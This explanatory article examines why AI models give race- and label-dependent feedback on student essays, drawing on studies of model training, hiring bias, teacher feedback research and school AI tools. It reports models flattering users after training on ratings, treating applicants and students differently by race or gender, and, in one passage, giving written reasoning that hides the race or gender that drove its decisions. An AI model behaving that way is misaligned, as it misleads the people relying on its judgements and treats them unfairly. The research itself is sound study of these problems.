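In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of human text, which produces a base model. Suppose the collection contains many remarks to students, and 30% of those to White students criticise the argument, compared with 20% of those to Black students (invented figures). A model that predicts this text well will give criticism a lower probability when the prompt mentions a Black student. It can learn to withhold criticism even if no text in the collection describes a teacher doing so.

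A model could learn to soften its criticism for certain groups from teachers' comments only if the text shows who the student was, and comments on schoolwork probably seldom do. Stereotypes in other kinds of writing are a likelier source for some of the Stanford results. A model could link Asian families with education, or Black Americans with "systemic" problems, without seeing any softened comments from teachers.

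If imitation is the cause, base models should already show human-like biases. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their supposed group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did. This suggests that bias between groups can come from human text, although the experiment did not involve students or feedback.

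The models' feedback only partly matches human feedback. They wrote less about a Black student's spelling, and were warmer to unmotivated students, than research on people would suggest. The models could still have picked up these differences by imitating human writing, which also includes pep talks for reluctant students. But imitation could explain almost any result, so it is hard to test without checking the training text. Neither OpenAI nor Meta has published the text it used to train the models in the Stanford study.

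### A prompt that asks for tailoring

The Stanford prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and ended with a label such as "The student is Asian". Someone reading it would probably assume the label was meant to inform the feedback.

After the first stage of training, developers train models to respond in a similar way, using examples of instructions and good replies. The details of the instruction usually matter in these examples. If a request for a recipe mentions a vegetarian guest, a good reply leaves out the meat. A label may therefore make the model favour comments that seem to suit the student described. The prompt doesn't include what an Asian student needs, so the model relies on associations from its training text.

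If this explanation is right, even an irrelevant description should change the comments, and labels should matter less if the prompt asks only about the essay. Names should have weaker effects, because a name on an essay is routine and does not look like a request.

Names had weaker effects in the Stanford study, which fits this prediction, though names are also less certain cues. The extra language about identity under the "White" label also fits the prediction.

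Models may also react to almost any change in a prompt. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), a study of AI in hiring, found that every model it tested was sensitive to changes unrelated to demographics.

The prompt's request to address the student's needs can explain why a model tailors its comments, but not why it praises one group and corrects another group's English. Models also show bias without such a request, since they treat job applicants differently when the prompt asks only for a decision. The wording may have made the effects in the Stanford study larger, but Tan and colleagues did not vary it to test this.

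### Training on human ratings

In a later stage of training, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce replies that the second model scores higher. If people tend to choose replies that compliment them or agree with them, the language model learns to flatter, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

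General leniency cannot explain the differences between labels, though. Suppose an essay has eight faults, and a strict model mentions six of them while a lenient one mentions four. If the lenient model mentions four whether the label is "Black" or "White", its leniency creates no difference between the labels.

Ratings could produce a difference only if raters judged replies differently depending on the student. They might dislike blunt criticism more when the prompt says that the student is Black or has a learning disability. The model would then learn the raters' positive feedback bias, even if its original training text contained none. Raters might also reward cultural references, since a survey cited by Tan and colleagues suggests that teachers want AI tools to respond to students' identities. The Stanford study did not test either possibility.

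Research on marking also gives only limited support to the idea that models are lenient. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays, with each model using four procedures. The human average was 66.1 out of 100. The AI average was significantly higher, by about 2 to 7 points, in six of the eight combinations of model and procedure.

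Both models gave the highest marks when they graded the essays one after another in the same chat. When they received only the marking criteria and a single essay, GPT-4o's average mark did not differ significantly from the human average, and GPT-5.1's was 3.6 points lower. This procedure is the closest to the Stanford experiment, which sent each essay separately.

The models also gave most essays similar marks. An essay that a human marker gave 50 would typically get about 16 points more from a model, and one given 80 would get about 13 points less. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports that three newer AI systems similarly overvalued the weakest work and undervalued the best when marking more than 750 psychology essays.

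Part of this pattern may come from errors in the human marks. Only one person marked each bioscience essay, so some of the lowest marks may have been too harsh and some of the highest too generous. Flattery should raise the marks of good essays too, or at least not lower them, so the results look more like a reluctance to give extreme marks. ETS found that GPT-4o scored school essays lower than people did, which is further evidence against general leniency.

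As with the ETS scores, avoiding extreme marks could still affect some groups more than others in a real classroom. It cannot explain the Stanford results, because the essays were the same under every label.

### Training against prejudice

Developers also train models not to demean social groups, for example by lowering the score of any reply that disparages someone because of their race or gender. This is meant to teach the model that group membership shouldn't affect how it judges a person, but the model could instead learn to avoid saying anything negative about members of certain groups. It might then be less likely to tell a Black student "Your argument is unclear", even when that is fair criticism, and more likely to praise the student's work.

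If this is right, models should also favour these groups in other judgements, such as hiring. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* with 14 models and real American job advertisements. They created pairs of applicants who were identical except for names associated with Black or White people, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, treated both applicants the same in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443.

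Gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points in favour of White applicants

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and none significantly favoured White applicants. The table gives results for six models, including three from the Stanford study (GPT-3.5-turbo and the two Llama models).

| Model | Released | Gap by race, in percentage points | Gap by gender, in percentage points |
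|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 2.1 for White applicants | 1.9 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | No clear gap | 5.8 for women |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.6 for Black applicants | 1.9 for women |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.0 for Black applicants | 0.8 for women |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 2024 | No clear gap | 0.5 for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Gao and colleagues suggest that training at first overcorrected for bias against Black and female applicants, and that better methods later brought some models closer to neutral. But the comparison between model generations is weak because only one model dates from 2023.

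Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps. The models showed almost no bias when prompts were simple and warned against discrimination. But when the researchers added a description of a real company, Meta, three leading models, including GPT-4o, favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap reached 12 points in other realistic scenarios, and any clear bias favoured Black or female applicants.

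The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap stayed about the same when they removed that language. Every prompt also contained an instruction against bias, which may have helped bias the models in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues used no such instruction and found racial gaps of at most about 3 points.

Results from other hiring studies are less consistent. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were more likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models reproduced many familiar race and gender disparities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews results in both directions and suggests that the difference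 may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in the job description.

It is also unclear whether hiring bias and feedback bias have the same cause. Tan and colleagues found similar themes in all four of their models, yet GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White job applicants and Llama-3.3 70B showed no clear racial preference. If overcorrection caused the warmer feedback to Black students, these two models should probably have favoured Black applicants too. The difference might instead come from how the tests indicated race, since the hiring test used names and the main Stanford test stated the student's race.

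Overcorrection also explains the results for some other labels poorly. Developers probably didn't train models to avoid prejudice against unmotivated students, but those students received some of the warmest comments. And training that suppressed stereotypes too strongly should not have led models to give Hispanic students more advice about their English.

### Polite answers and biased associations

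Training against prejudice may change what a model says openly but leave many stereotypes in place. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found evidence of this in eight models trained with human ratings.

GPT-4 did well on standard tests of bias. For example, when a question did not show which of two people was at fault, it answered 98% of the time that there was not enough information to tell. But when researchers asked it to pair each word in a list with one of two groups, in one reply it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black".

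The researchers scored a reply by adding two proportions and subtracting 1. Suppose a model divides seven wedding words and seven office words between Julia and Ben. Julia gets five wedding words and one office word, and Ben gets the other two wedding words and six office words.

Bias = 5/6 + 6/8 − 1 ≈ 0.58

A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 means every word follows the stereotype. On average, the models showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

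They also made stereotyped choices between people, such as recommending a Black candidate for a secretarial job and a White candidate for an executive one. GPT-4 showed less bias when it considered one person at a time, as the models did in the Stanford study. Bai and colleagues suggest training on human ratings may be partly responsible because it also relies on comparisons, but they did not test this.

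If the same thing happens in feedback, overcorrection and imitation could both affect the same comment. A model could compliment a Hispanic student's essay because of its later training and still suggest "family responsibilities" as an example because of a stereotype it learned earlier.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta trained further. The base model agreed with openly stated stereotypes about Black people 49.6% of the time, and the further-trained model 8.1%. But when the models had to pair words, the share of answers that linked "black" with guilt, weapons or other negative ideas rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected from random pairing.

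The researchers think the further-trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so its training against racial prejudice had little effect. To test this, they altered the internal activity of a smaller Llama model so that it represented the words as races. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the further-trained 70B model gave the stereotyped answer 38.5% of the time. That is below 50%, so the model leaned slightly against the stereotype, as we would expect from overcorrection. This result is more relevant to the Stanford labels than the one for "black" and "white", because those labels also made race clear.

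*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that having a model reason before it answers reduces some but not all of these hidden biases.

### How far models resemble people

The table compares the Stanford results with the research on people.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black student's argument | More favourable comments in several experiments | More words of praise and fewer about claims and evidence |
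| Black student's spelling and grammar | Corrected as usual | Fewer words about spelling and grammar |
| Unmotivated student | Theory predicts reproach | Warmer comments |
| Possible pressure against criticism | Fear of looking or feeling prejudiced | Lower scores for some replies during training |
| How researchers can study the cause | Measure people's motives or change how they see themselves | Change the prompt, the training or the model's internal activity |

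Fear of appearing racist is an explanation of human behaviour, and the Stanford study contains no evidence of anything comparable in models. A model will write "great" more often after a certain label if its training made that word more probable there, whether or not anything like fear is involved.

Training that lowers the score of offensive replies happens before the model receives the essay, and the model's parameters stay the same from one student to the next. This training may resemble social disapproval, but it differs from the worry a teacher may have about how a particular student will react.

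Asking a model to explain itself does not solve the problem. In one of Karvonen and Marks' scenarios, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either.

Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores directly with those from the human Implicit Association Test, because the human test measures reaction times and theirs counts word choices. If a person and a model both wrote "Your personal story is powerful!", the wording alone would not show that they did so for the same reason.

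### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test the same model after each stage of its training, using the same essays and labels. Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so the researchers would measure the probability each version assigned to a fixed set of praising and critical comments. Once the model could write usable feedback, readers who did not know the label would also count the praise and criticism in it.

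The experiment would need three further comparisons:

- **Two instructions.** One would ask the model to address the student's needs, and the other would ask it to comment only on the essay.
- **An irrelevant label.** "The student is left-handed" would show how much the comments change in response to any description.
- **Two versions of the later training.** Both would use ratings of general quality, but only one would include examples meant to prevent prejudice.

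Each explanation predicts a different result.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The base model already favours praise for some groups |
| Instruction | The differences shrink when the prompt asks only about the essay, and the irrelevant label also changes the comments |
| Human ratings | The differences appear or grow after training on ratings, even without the examples against prejudice |
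| Overcorrection | The differences appear or grow only in the version trained with those examples |

Researchers could also test the raters directly by showing them the same two comments on an essay, one blunt and one gentle, and changing only the description of the student. If raters chose the gentle comment more often when the student was described as Black, their ratings could teach a model to do the same.

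Sun and colleagues carried out part of this plan by comparing a model before and after its later training, but they studied word associations, not feedback. Tan and colleagues did study feedback, but they used only one basic instruction and tested no base models. Gao and colleagues compared older and newer models, which can differ in size and training text as well as in their training against prejudice.

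## What praise and criticism do to the students who receive them

Tan and colleagues object to praise that replaces criticism because they expect students who receive it to learn less. One reason is that students are less likely to fix a weakness if nobody points it out. In Benoît and colleagues' experiment, writers who received more concrete advice improved their essays more. But criticism helps only if students act on it, and they may ignore comments that seem unfair. They may also take easy praise as a sign that the reader expects little of them. The harm from biased feedback therefore depends on both which comments students receive and how they interpret them.

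### Doubts about what a comment means

A Black student whose White teacher writes "This paragraph is weak" may wonder whether a White student would have received the same comment. Praise can raise a similar doubt, since the teacher may have written "Great work!" because the essay was good or because they feared seeming prejudiced. Psychologists call this attributional ambiguity, meaning that a person cannot tell whether a comment is a response to their work or to their group.

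In *Social Stigma*, Crocker, Voelkl and colleagues (1991) studied how this uncertainty affects people's feelings. In their first experiment, women received a negative evaluation from a man. Those who had reason to think he was sexist blamed his prejudice and felt less depressed than the other women. In the second experiment, Black and White students received positive or negative comments from a White student who could or could not see them. Black students were more likely to attribute the comments to prejudice when the other student could see them. Being visible protected their self-esteem after negative comments but lowered it after positive ones.

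The comments in the second experiment were about the students themselves, not their writing, but the result suggests that praise can hurt when the person receiving it suspects that race is the reason for it. Blaming criticism on prejudice may spare a student's feelings, but if the paragraph really is weak, the student has dismissed useful information.

### Praise and sympathy as signs of low expectations

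Students can also draw discouraging conclusions from kindness when prejudice isn't an issue. In experiments that Wulf-Uwe Meyer and colleagues published in 1979, participants read about two students who did equally well on an easy task. The teacher praised one and responded neutrally to the other. Adults tended to conclude that the teacher thought the praised student was less able, since there is little reason to praise an easy success unless it took unusual effort.

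According to attribution theory, teachers feel pity when they think a student failed for lack of ability and anger when they think the student didn't try. A student who sees either reaction can therefore infer what the teacher believes. Sandra Graham tested this in 1984 by having children fail at a set of puzzles. Children were more likely to blame their own low ability if the experimenter responded with sympathy, and a lack of effort if the experimenter seemed angry.

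A more recent experiment with people learning English, *Does My Teacher Believe I Can Improve?*, compared consoling feedback, feedback about improvement, and a control condition. Learners who received consolation were the most likely to think the teacher saw their ability as fixed, scoring 3.20 on this measure, compared with 2.73 in the control group and 2.06 in the improvement group. They also felt less competent than the other two groups. But consolation did not significantly change learners' own beliefs about whether language ability can improve.

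These findings apply less clearly to ordinary comments on an essay. Meyer's participants could compare the teacher's reactions to two students, while a student reading "Great start to your argument!" usually doesn't know what the teacher wrote to anyone else. Sympathy is also more revealing than praise, because it implies that something has gone wrong. A student who gets a warm comment on a mediocre essay may believe the essay is good, and so stay confident but have no reason to revise it.

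### Criticism with high standards and assurance

A White teacher who criticises a Black student may therefore seem prejudiced, and one who offers only praise may seem to expect little of the student. In *The Mentor's Dilemma*, Cohen, Steele and Ross (1999) looked for a way to give criticism that Black students would trust.

*Currently reading Cohen, Steele & Ross (1999)* (Glessmer, 2023) describes the procedure. Black and White undergraduates wrote an essay by hand, and the researchers attached a photograph of each writer so that the students knew the reviewer would see their race. A week later, the students read critical comments from a reviewer whose name suggested he or she was White. Some received only the criticism. Others also received general praise, a statement about high standards, or the same statement with an assurance that the student could meet those standards. This last version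 is called wise feedback.

The table combines the results of two experiments, one testing praise and the other testing high standards alone. It draws on the published abstract and a longer summary, *Cohen, Steele, & Ross, 1999*.

| What the reviewer added to the criticism | Black students' suspicion of bias | Black students' motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Higher than White students' | Lower than White students' |
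| General praise | Somewhat higher than White students' | Not clearly better than with criticism alone |
| High standards | About the same as White students' | Lower than White students' |
| High standards and assurance | About the same as White students' | About the same as White students' |

A statement about high standards gave students an innocent explanation for the criticism, but it did not tell them whether the reviewer thought they could do well. Telling students they could do better was not enough by itself either. In a third experiment by Cohen, it helped only when the reviewer also mentioned high standards. Without that mention, "you can do better" might mean only that a bad essay could become a mediocre one.

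White students responded in much the same way to every version, perhaps because they had less reason to suspect bias in the first place.

The experiments are evidence against the common advice to soften criticism with a compliment, at least when the compliment is general. They are weaker evidence about praise that replaces criticism, because every student received all the critical comments. The researchers asked students how motivated they were but did not measure whether they went on to write a better essay.

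### A teacher's note to seventh-graders

In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2013) tested the idea in classrooms and measured what students did. Their first experiment involved 44 seventh-graders, half Black and half White, at a middle-class suburban school in the north-eastern United States. The students wrote an essay about a personal hero, and their White teachers commented on it as usual. The teachers corrected an average of eight spelling, punctuation and grammar errors per essay and also asked higher-order questions such as "How is a hero different from an 'idol'?"

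The researchers then attached one of two notes. The teachers had handwritten the notes earlier without knowing which students would get which one. The wise note explained the comments by saying, "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." The neutral note said the teacher was giving the comments "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". Students had about a week to hand in an optional revision.

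In a second experiment the following year, with 44 new students, the teachers required a revision, and 79% of students handed one in. The table shows the unadjusted results of both experiments.

| | Neutral note | Wise note |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1: share who revised** | | |
| Black students | 27% | 64% |
| White students | 64% | 82% |
| **Experiment 2: score of revised essay, out of 15** | | |
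| Black students | 9.3 | 11.5 |
| White students | 11.6 | 12.1 |

Accounts of the first experiment often report a larger gap for Black students, 17% with the neutral note and 71% with the wise note. These estimates adjust for gender, teacher and the quality of the first draft. The raw percentages correspond to about three out of 11 students with the neutral note and seven out of 11 with the wise note. With so few students, the raw difference would not be statistically significant.

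The second experiment gives the result more support. Independent markers, who knew neither the students' race nor which note they had received, scored Black students' revisions 1.9 points higher with the wise note but found no clear difference for White students. Students of both races made more of the teacher's suggested corrections after the wise note, about 5.5 on average compared with 2.2.

Yeager and colleagues conclude that the note mainly helped Black students. In both experiments, the effect was significant for Black students and not for White students, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. The data are therefore also consistent with the note helping both groups by similar amounts.

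Stronger evidence about why the note worked comes from students' trust in their school, measured by several earlier surveys about whether teachers treated them fairly. Among Black students who received the neutral note in the second experiment, those with more trust wrote much better revisions (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). Among those who received the wise note, the correlation was only 0.06. Trust had no such link with the quality of first drafts, so the distrustful students were not simply weaker writers and seem to have fallen behind only after they were criticized.

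A third experiment tried to change how students interpreted all their teachers' criticism. Some of the 76 students, all at a New York high school, read short statements, supposedly by older students, explaining that teachers criticise work because they believe in the writer. By the end of the semester, Black students who had read them had average grades 3.7 points higher on a 100-point scale than Black students in the control groups. They also got a D or lower in 23% of their core courses, compared with 43% for Black students in the control groups. Once again, the effect on White students was not significant, and neither was the difference between the effects on Black and White students.

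All these students received criticism or thought about how to interpret it, so the experiments did not test what happens when a teacher leaves criticism out. They show that giving every student the same corrections is not enough, because many of the Black students who got the neutral note did not use the corrections.

### Replications and teacher training

*Wise feedback and trust in higher education* (2024) reports the first attempt to reproduce Yeager and colleagues' results in a new setting. The experiment randomly gave 94 undergraduates either a wise message or a control message with their instructor's criticism. The wise message did not have the expected effects. Students in both groups already trusted their instructors and the university, and continued to do so all semester.

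High trust could plausibly explain the failure, since the seventh-graders who trusted their school didn't clearly benefit from the note either. But this explanation came after the results. Researchers could test it better by recruiting several hundred students with low trust and stating in advance how large an effect they expect.

Kalkstein and colleagues, who designed a training course in wise feedback, cite research by Yeager and colleagues (2017) to argue that one well-timed note can sustain students' trust and improve their path through school. Like the earlier work, that research concerns an age when many minority students begin to lose trust in their teachers, so it doesn't show that a similar message would help a university student.

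The training course, from Stanford University and the nonprofit Leading Educators, aims to get teachers to use the method themselves. *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback* (Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues, 2025) reports on a pilot from spring 2023. In the course, which takes about five hours, teachers complete an online lesson, survey their students about criticism, lead a class discussion and then plan how to keep using wise feedback.

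Teachers who finished the online lesson rated its usefulness 4 out of 5 on average, and 93% said they had learned something meaningful. But the researchers had emailed more than 900 teachers, of whom 36 signed up for the course, 27 finished the lesson and 23 held the discussion. Those who stayed were probably unusually interested in feedback, and each was promised a $200 gift card.

When the lesson asked teachers to write a note to a student, 55% of the notes both explained the criticism and linked it to high standards and a belief in the student. So even keen teachers often left out part of the message just after learning about it. Asking teachers to express high expectations also carries a risk, because in the USC experiment it led more maths teachers to criticise students' ability.

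In the pilot's survey of more than 600 students, those who said they received critical feedback more often also found it more helpful and were more likely to think their teacher believed in them. These correlations were moderate, at 0.40 and 0.34, and do not show that criticism caused these views, since teachers who believe in their students may do many other things that students appreciate. But the correlations are evidence against the idea that students generally take frequent criticism as an insult.

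The pilot looked at how teachers responded to the course, not at whether their students became better writers.

The wording of the criticism may matter as well as the message around it. Griffiths, Murdock-Perriera and Eberhardt wrote in 2023 about "agentic" feedback, which leaves the writer in charge of the revision. Their title includes an example, "Can you tell me more about this?" A teacher who instead writes "Add a second example here" also points out that something is missing, but decides for the student what to add.

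### How students respond to AI feedback

Trials of AI feedback provide better evidence of what students lose when they receive no substantive comments. Liu and Shi (2026), in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, randomly assigned 312 undergraduates to receive comments from an AI model (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-27B), comments from a teacher, or only an instruction to review their essay. Students then had 40 minutes to revise. The table gives the results for the 287 who finished.

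| | No comments | AI comments | Teacher comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised essay, out of 100 (adjusted) | 48.3 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| Change from first draft | −13.2 | −7.1 | −7.0 |
| Interest in the writing task, from 1 to 7 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Comments from either source were worth about 6 points, or 0.6 standard deviations. But the average revision was worse than the first draft in all three groups, so the comments only made the decline smaller. Liu and Shi suggest that students ran out of time to finish larger changes and had little reason to try hard because their course credit didn't depend on the result.

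Of these results, this one comes closest to measuring how much students lose when they get no feedback, but it is a poor guide to how much they lose when one or two criticisms are missing. The control group received no comments on their essays, so they also missed the reminder of the marking criteria that the comments provided. A student who gets four suggestions instead of six should lose much less, unless the two missing suggestions are the important ones.

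Other trials have found smaller benefits. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an experiment by Jennifer Meyer and colleagues, in which students revised their texts with feedback from GPT-3.5-turbo or with only a general instruction to revise. The AI feedback improved revisions by 0.19 standard deviations. It also increased motivation for future writing and positive emotions by about 0.35 standard deviations each.

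*Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) describes a much larger project with 10,195 school students, in which teachers edited or added to an AI model's suggestions before students saw them. The average grade teachers gave rose from 75.2 for first drafts to 80.3 for revisions. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the comments from the effect of having a second try.

More detailed comments do not always lead to more revision. Farrokhnia and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less*, compared AI and teacher feedback on argumentative essays. They randomly assigned 70 graduate students to receive either a teacher's comments or AI comments from one of two prompts, according to Hargis's *AI vs Teacher Feedback*. The researchers concluded that good feedback is not enough unless students engage with it. Liu and Shi similarly found that students who said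 they had thought more carefully about their comments wrote better revisions, though those students may have been more diligent anyway.

Students can also improve an essay without learning from the feedback. A student can follow the advice "Name one group that volunteers have helped" without understanding why a specific example is more persuasive, and then make the same mistake next month. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes research on programming in which almost all the benefits of AI feedback disappeared once students no longer had it. To show that biased feedback slows learning, a study would have to look at a later essay that students write without help.

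Students may also give less weight to warmth from a machine. Liu and Shi found that the teacher's comments gave students a stronger feeling that someone cared about their writing than the AI's did (4.65 versus 4.12). This difference statistically accounted for the teacher's advantage in motivation. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) cites research by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which students rated AI feedback lower after learning its source, especially on genuineness. But *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025) cites one study in which students trusted AI feedback more than a teacher's, and another in which they were evenly split.

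If students find a machine's praise less genuine than a teacher's, it may encourage them less. It may also do less harm, because a student who thinks a program has no opinion of them has no reason to take its praise as a sign of low expectations. But if a teacher passes on the AI's comments as their own, the student may take the praise for the teacher's opinion, without knowing that a label in the prompt influenced it.

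These results are all averages, so they don't show whether the comments worked better for some groups of students than for others. Liu and Shi also removed names and other identifying information from the essays before the model received them. This protects students' privacy, but the trial therefore can't show what happens when a model is told who wrote an essay.

None of the studies discussed so far has measured what students learn from feedback that changed with a label. Tan and colleagues measured how the comments changed but did not give them to students, and the trials of AI feedback did not vary a label. Researchers could test this by generating comments on each student's essay with and without an accurate label, giving the student one version at random, and then comparing the two groups' revisions and the new essays they write some weeks later. A school might reasonably hesitate to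 take part if it expected one version to be worse, but some students may already be getting that version without anyone tracking the results.

### Does warmth keep discouraged students writing?

A teacher might defend the models' warmer comments by arguing that students who give up learn nothing, even if the criticism is accurate. Yeager and colleagues' first experiment offers some support, since most Black students who received ordinary criticism with a neutral note did not revise.

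Direct evidence also shows that good news can help. *Positive feedback as a lever to boost students' STEM outcomes* (Park and colleagues, 2024) compared college students who received positive feedback on calculus exams with students who received only objective feedback. Those who received positive feedback felt more confident in maths and had a stronger sense of belonging in it. These feelings predicted greater interest in science and technology subjects and higher final maths grades. *Relative Performance Feedback and the Effects of Being Above Average* (Brade, Himmler and Jäckle, 2022), a field experiment, found that telling first-year students their rank improved their performance only if they learned that they were above average.

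Neither result justifies leaving out criticism. Park and colleagues compared positive feedback with objective feedback alone, not with advice on how to improve. They also found that praise is less common in maths courses than in English courses, so a compliment on a calculus exam may mean more to a student than one on an essay. What the students in Brade and colleagues' experiment heard was true, and a teacher could not get the same effect for a whole class without lying to about half of the students.

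If warmer feedback contains less criticism, students have to act on a larger share of it to fix the same number of problems. For example, a student who receives ten criticisms and acts on four has acted on 40% of them. If warmer feedback contains only six criticisms, the student has to act on 67% of them to fix four problems. This is possible, because encouragement can have a large effect on effort. But if the four missing criticisms were about reasoning, working harder on spelling would not make up for them.

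The wise note avoids this trade-off. In Yeager and colleagues' second experiment, students who received it made more than twice as many corrections, and their teachers had not removed any criticism. If that result holds up in larger studies, a teacher who wants to encourage a student has little reason to criticize the essay less.

Failing students may need a different approach. Yeager and colleagues included only students with B and C averages in their first two experiments, partly because they thought failing students would find the note insincere. For a student who has almost stopped writing, a teacher might sensibly start with one strength and one manageable correction and save other criticism for later. But a tool that comments on each essay separately isn't set up to return to the criticism it left out.

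The defence also fits only some of the Stanford results. It could justify gentle comments for a student described as unmotivated, and the sample comment in that case still asked for evidence from the article. It cannot justify warmer comments for students described only as Black or female, because neither label indicates whether a student is discouraged. Students described as low achievers might well be discouraged, yet the models gave them blunter corrections and less praise than they gave high achievers.

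## What school tools know about students, and proposals for fairer feedback

School tools are more likely to receive some of the labels in the Stanford experiment than others. As The Hechinger Report points out, teachers are unlikely to type in a student's race. They have more reason to mention a learning disability, limited English or a lack of effort, because these seem relevant to teaching.

### What student information reaches the tools

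A 2024 version of MagicSchool's *Terms of Service* bars teachers from entering names, addresses or other details that identify a student. MagicSchool also says that no identifying information leaves its platform. These rules protect privacy, but teachers can still enter labels that don't identify anyone, such as "This student has a learning disability."

*AI Teacher Assistants*, a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for children, recommends that teachers share "information about students' learning needs and challenges" with AI teaching tools.

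Students can also use MagicSchool directly. According to MagicSchool's *Notice of Magic School’s Practices Relating to Children’s Online Privacy*, the company collects a child's name and, if the school uses its own login system, an email address, grade level and school ID. The notice does not list race or disability. But outside AI providers process what students write, so anything an essay reveals about its author may still reach a model.

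Brisk can draw on more of a school's data. According to Brisk Teaching's *Privacy Notice* (2025), a linked Google account may supply names, class lists and students' submissions, and the company shares personal data with the firms behind its AI features. When a teacher asks for feedback on an essay, Brisk Teaching stores the request and the reply, including any name in them, but not the essay. A newer product, Brisk Next, helps teachers plan using "real data from their students", according to Brisk Teaching's *The Safest AI Tool that Ensures Student and Teacher Privacy in Schools*. The company says it might, for example, build a profile of a student's reading level to recommend books. If such a profile were also included in a request for feedback to the model, it would work much like the Stanford achievement labels, but these documents don't show that this happens.

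Khan Academy, which makes Khanmigo, does not share names or personal information with the companies that supply its language models, according to its *How is my child's privacy and security protected*. It may still hold such information for other purposes. Its *What student data is collected for interim assessments* lists race, gender, English-learner status and special education status among the details that districts can provide. A small group of analysts uses these details to check whether test questions are fair.

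Other learning platforms receive these details from schools. *Student Demographic Data (School & District)*, by Studnitski, explains how districts can send data on students' gender, race, poverty, special education and English proficiency to the assessment platform Formative, which then shows teachers results for each group. IXL collects similar data for its reports to administrators. Under Century's *Privacy Policy Update May 2026* (2026), however, the learning platform processes ethnicity and special educational needs only when a school expressly instructs it to.

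None of these companies says it includes a student's race in requests for writing feedback. But Phalen told Sparks that researchers do not know what information AI tools can access once schools connect them to other systems. The Stanford conditions are therefore most realistic for disability, language and achievement, while a model is more likely to receive only implied cues about race and gender.

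### Common Sense Media's test of behaviour plans

Common Sense Media (2025) assessed four AI assistants for teachers: MagicSchool, Khanmigo's Teacher Assistant, Curipod and Google's Gemini in Google Classroom. It rated the category a moderate risk. In its main test for racial bias, it examined plans from MagicSchool and Gemini for managing a student's behaviour.

Testers asked AI teacher tools for a behavior plan for a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025). They ran the same prompt 50 times with names associated with White students and 50 times with names associated with Black students, using equal numbers of male and female names.

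Overall, students with names associated with Black people got more punitive and less supportive plans. For Annie, Gemini recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, but did not mention positive reinforcement.

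Robbie Torney, who directs the nonprofit's AI programmes, thought the plans for the Black students looked "pretty good" when he read them one at a time (quoted in Prothero, 2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*). He noticed the differences only when he compared the two full sets.

Google and MagicSchool both said they could not reproduce the results, but Google turned off a shortcut that prompted teachers to ask Gemini for behaviour strategies while it did more testing. MagicSchool told Chalkbeat that it warns users about bias and tells them not to enter names, and that it was working with Common Sense Media to improve its bias detection. MagicSchool's website was promoting the assistant as "an unbiased tool to aid in decision-making for restorative practices".

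The companies' replies are weak evidence without details of their tests. A model's wording varies from one run to the next, so failing to get the same plan for Lakeesha would not be evidence against the result, but finding no average difference across 100 new plans would be. The evidence for the result is also limited, because three quoted plans illustrate a pattern without showing how large it was.

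The behaviour plans were also biased in a different direction from the Stanford feedback, where the "Black" label led to warmer comments. A tool could be too gentle about a Black student's essay and too harsh about the same student's behaviour, so a school can't infer bias in one task from bias in the other.

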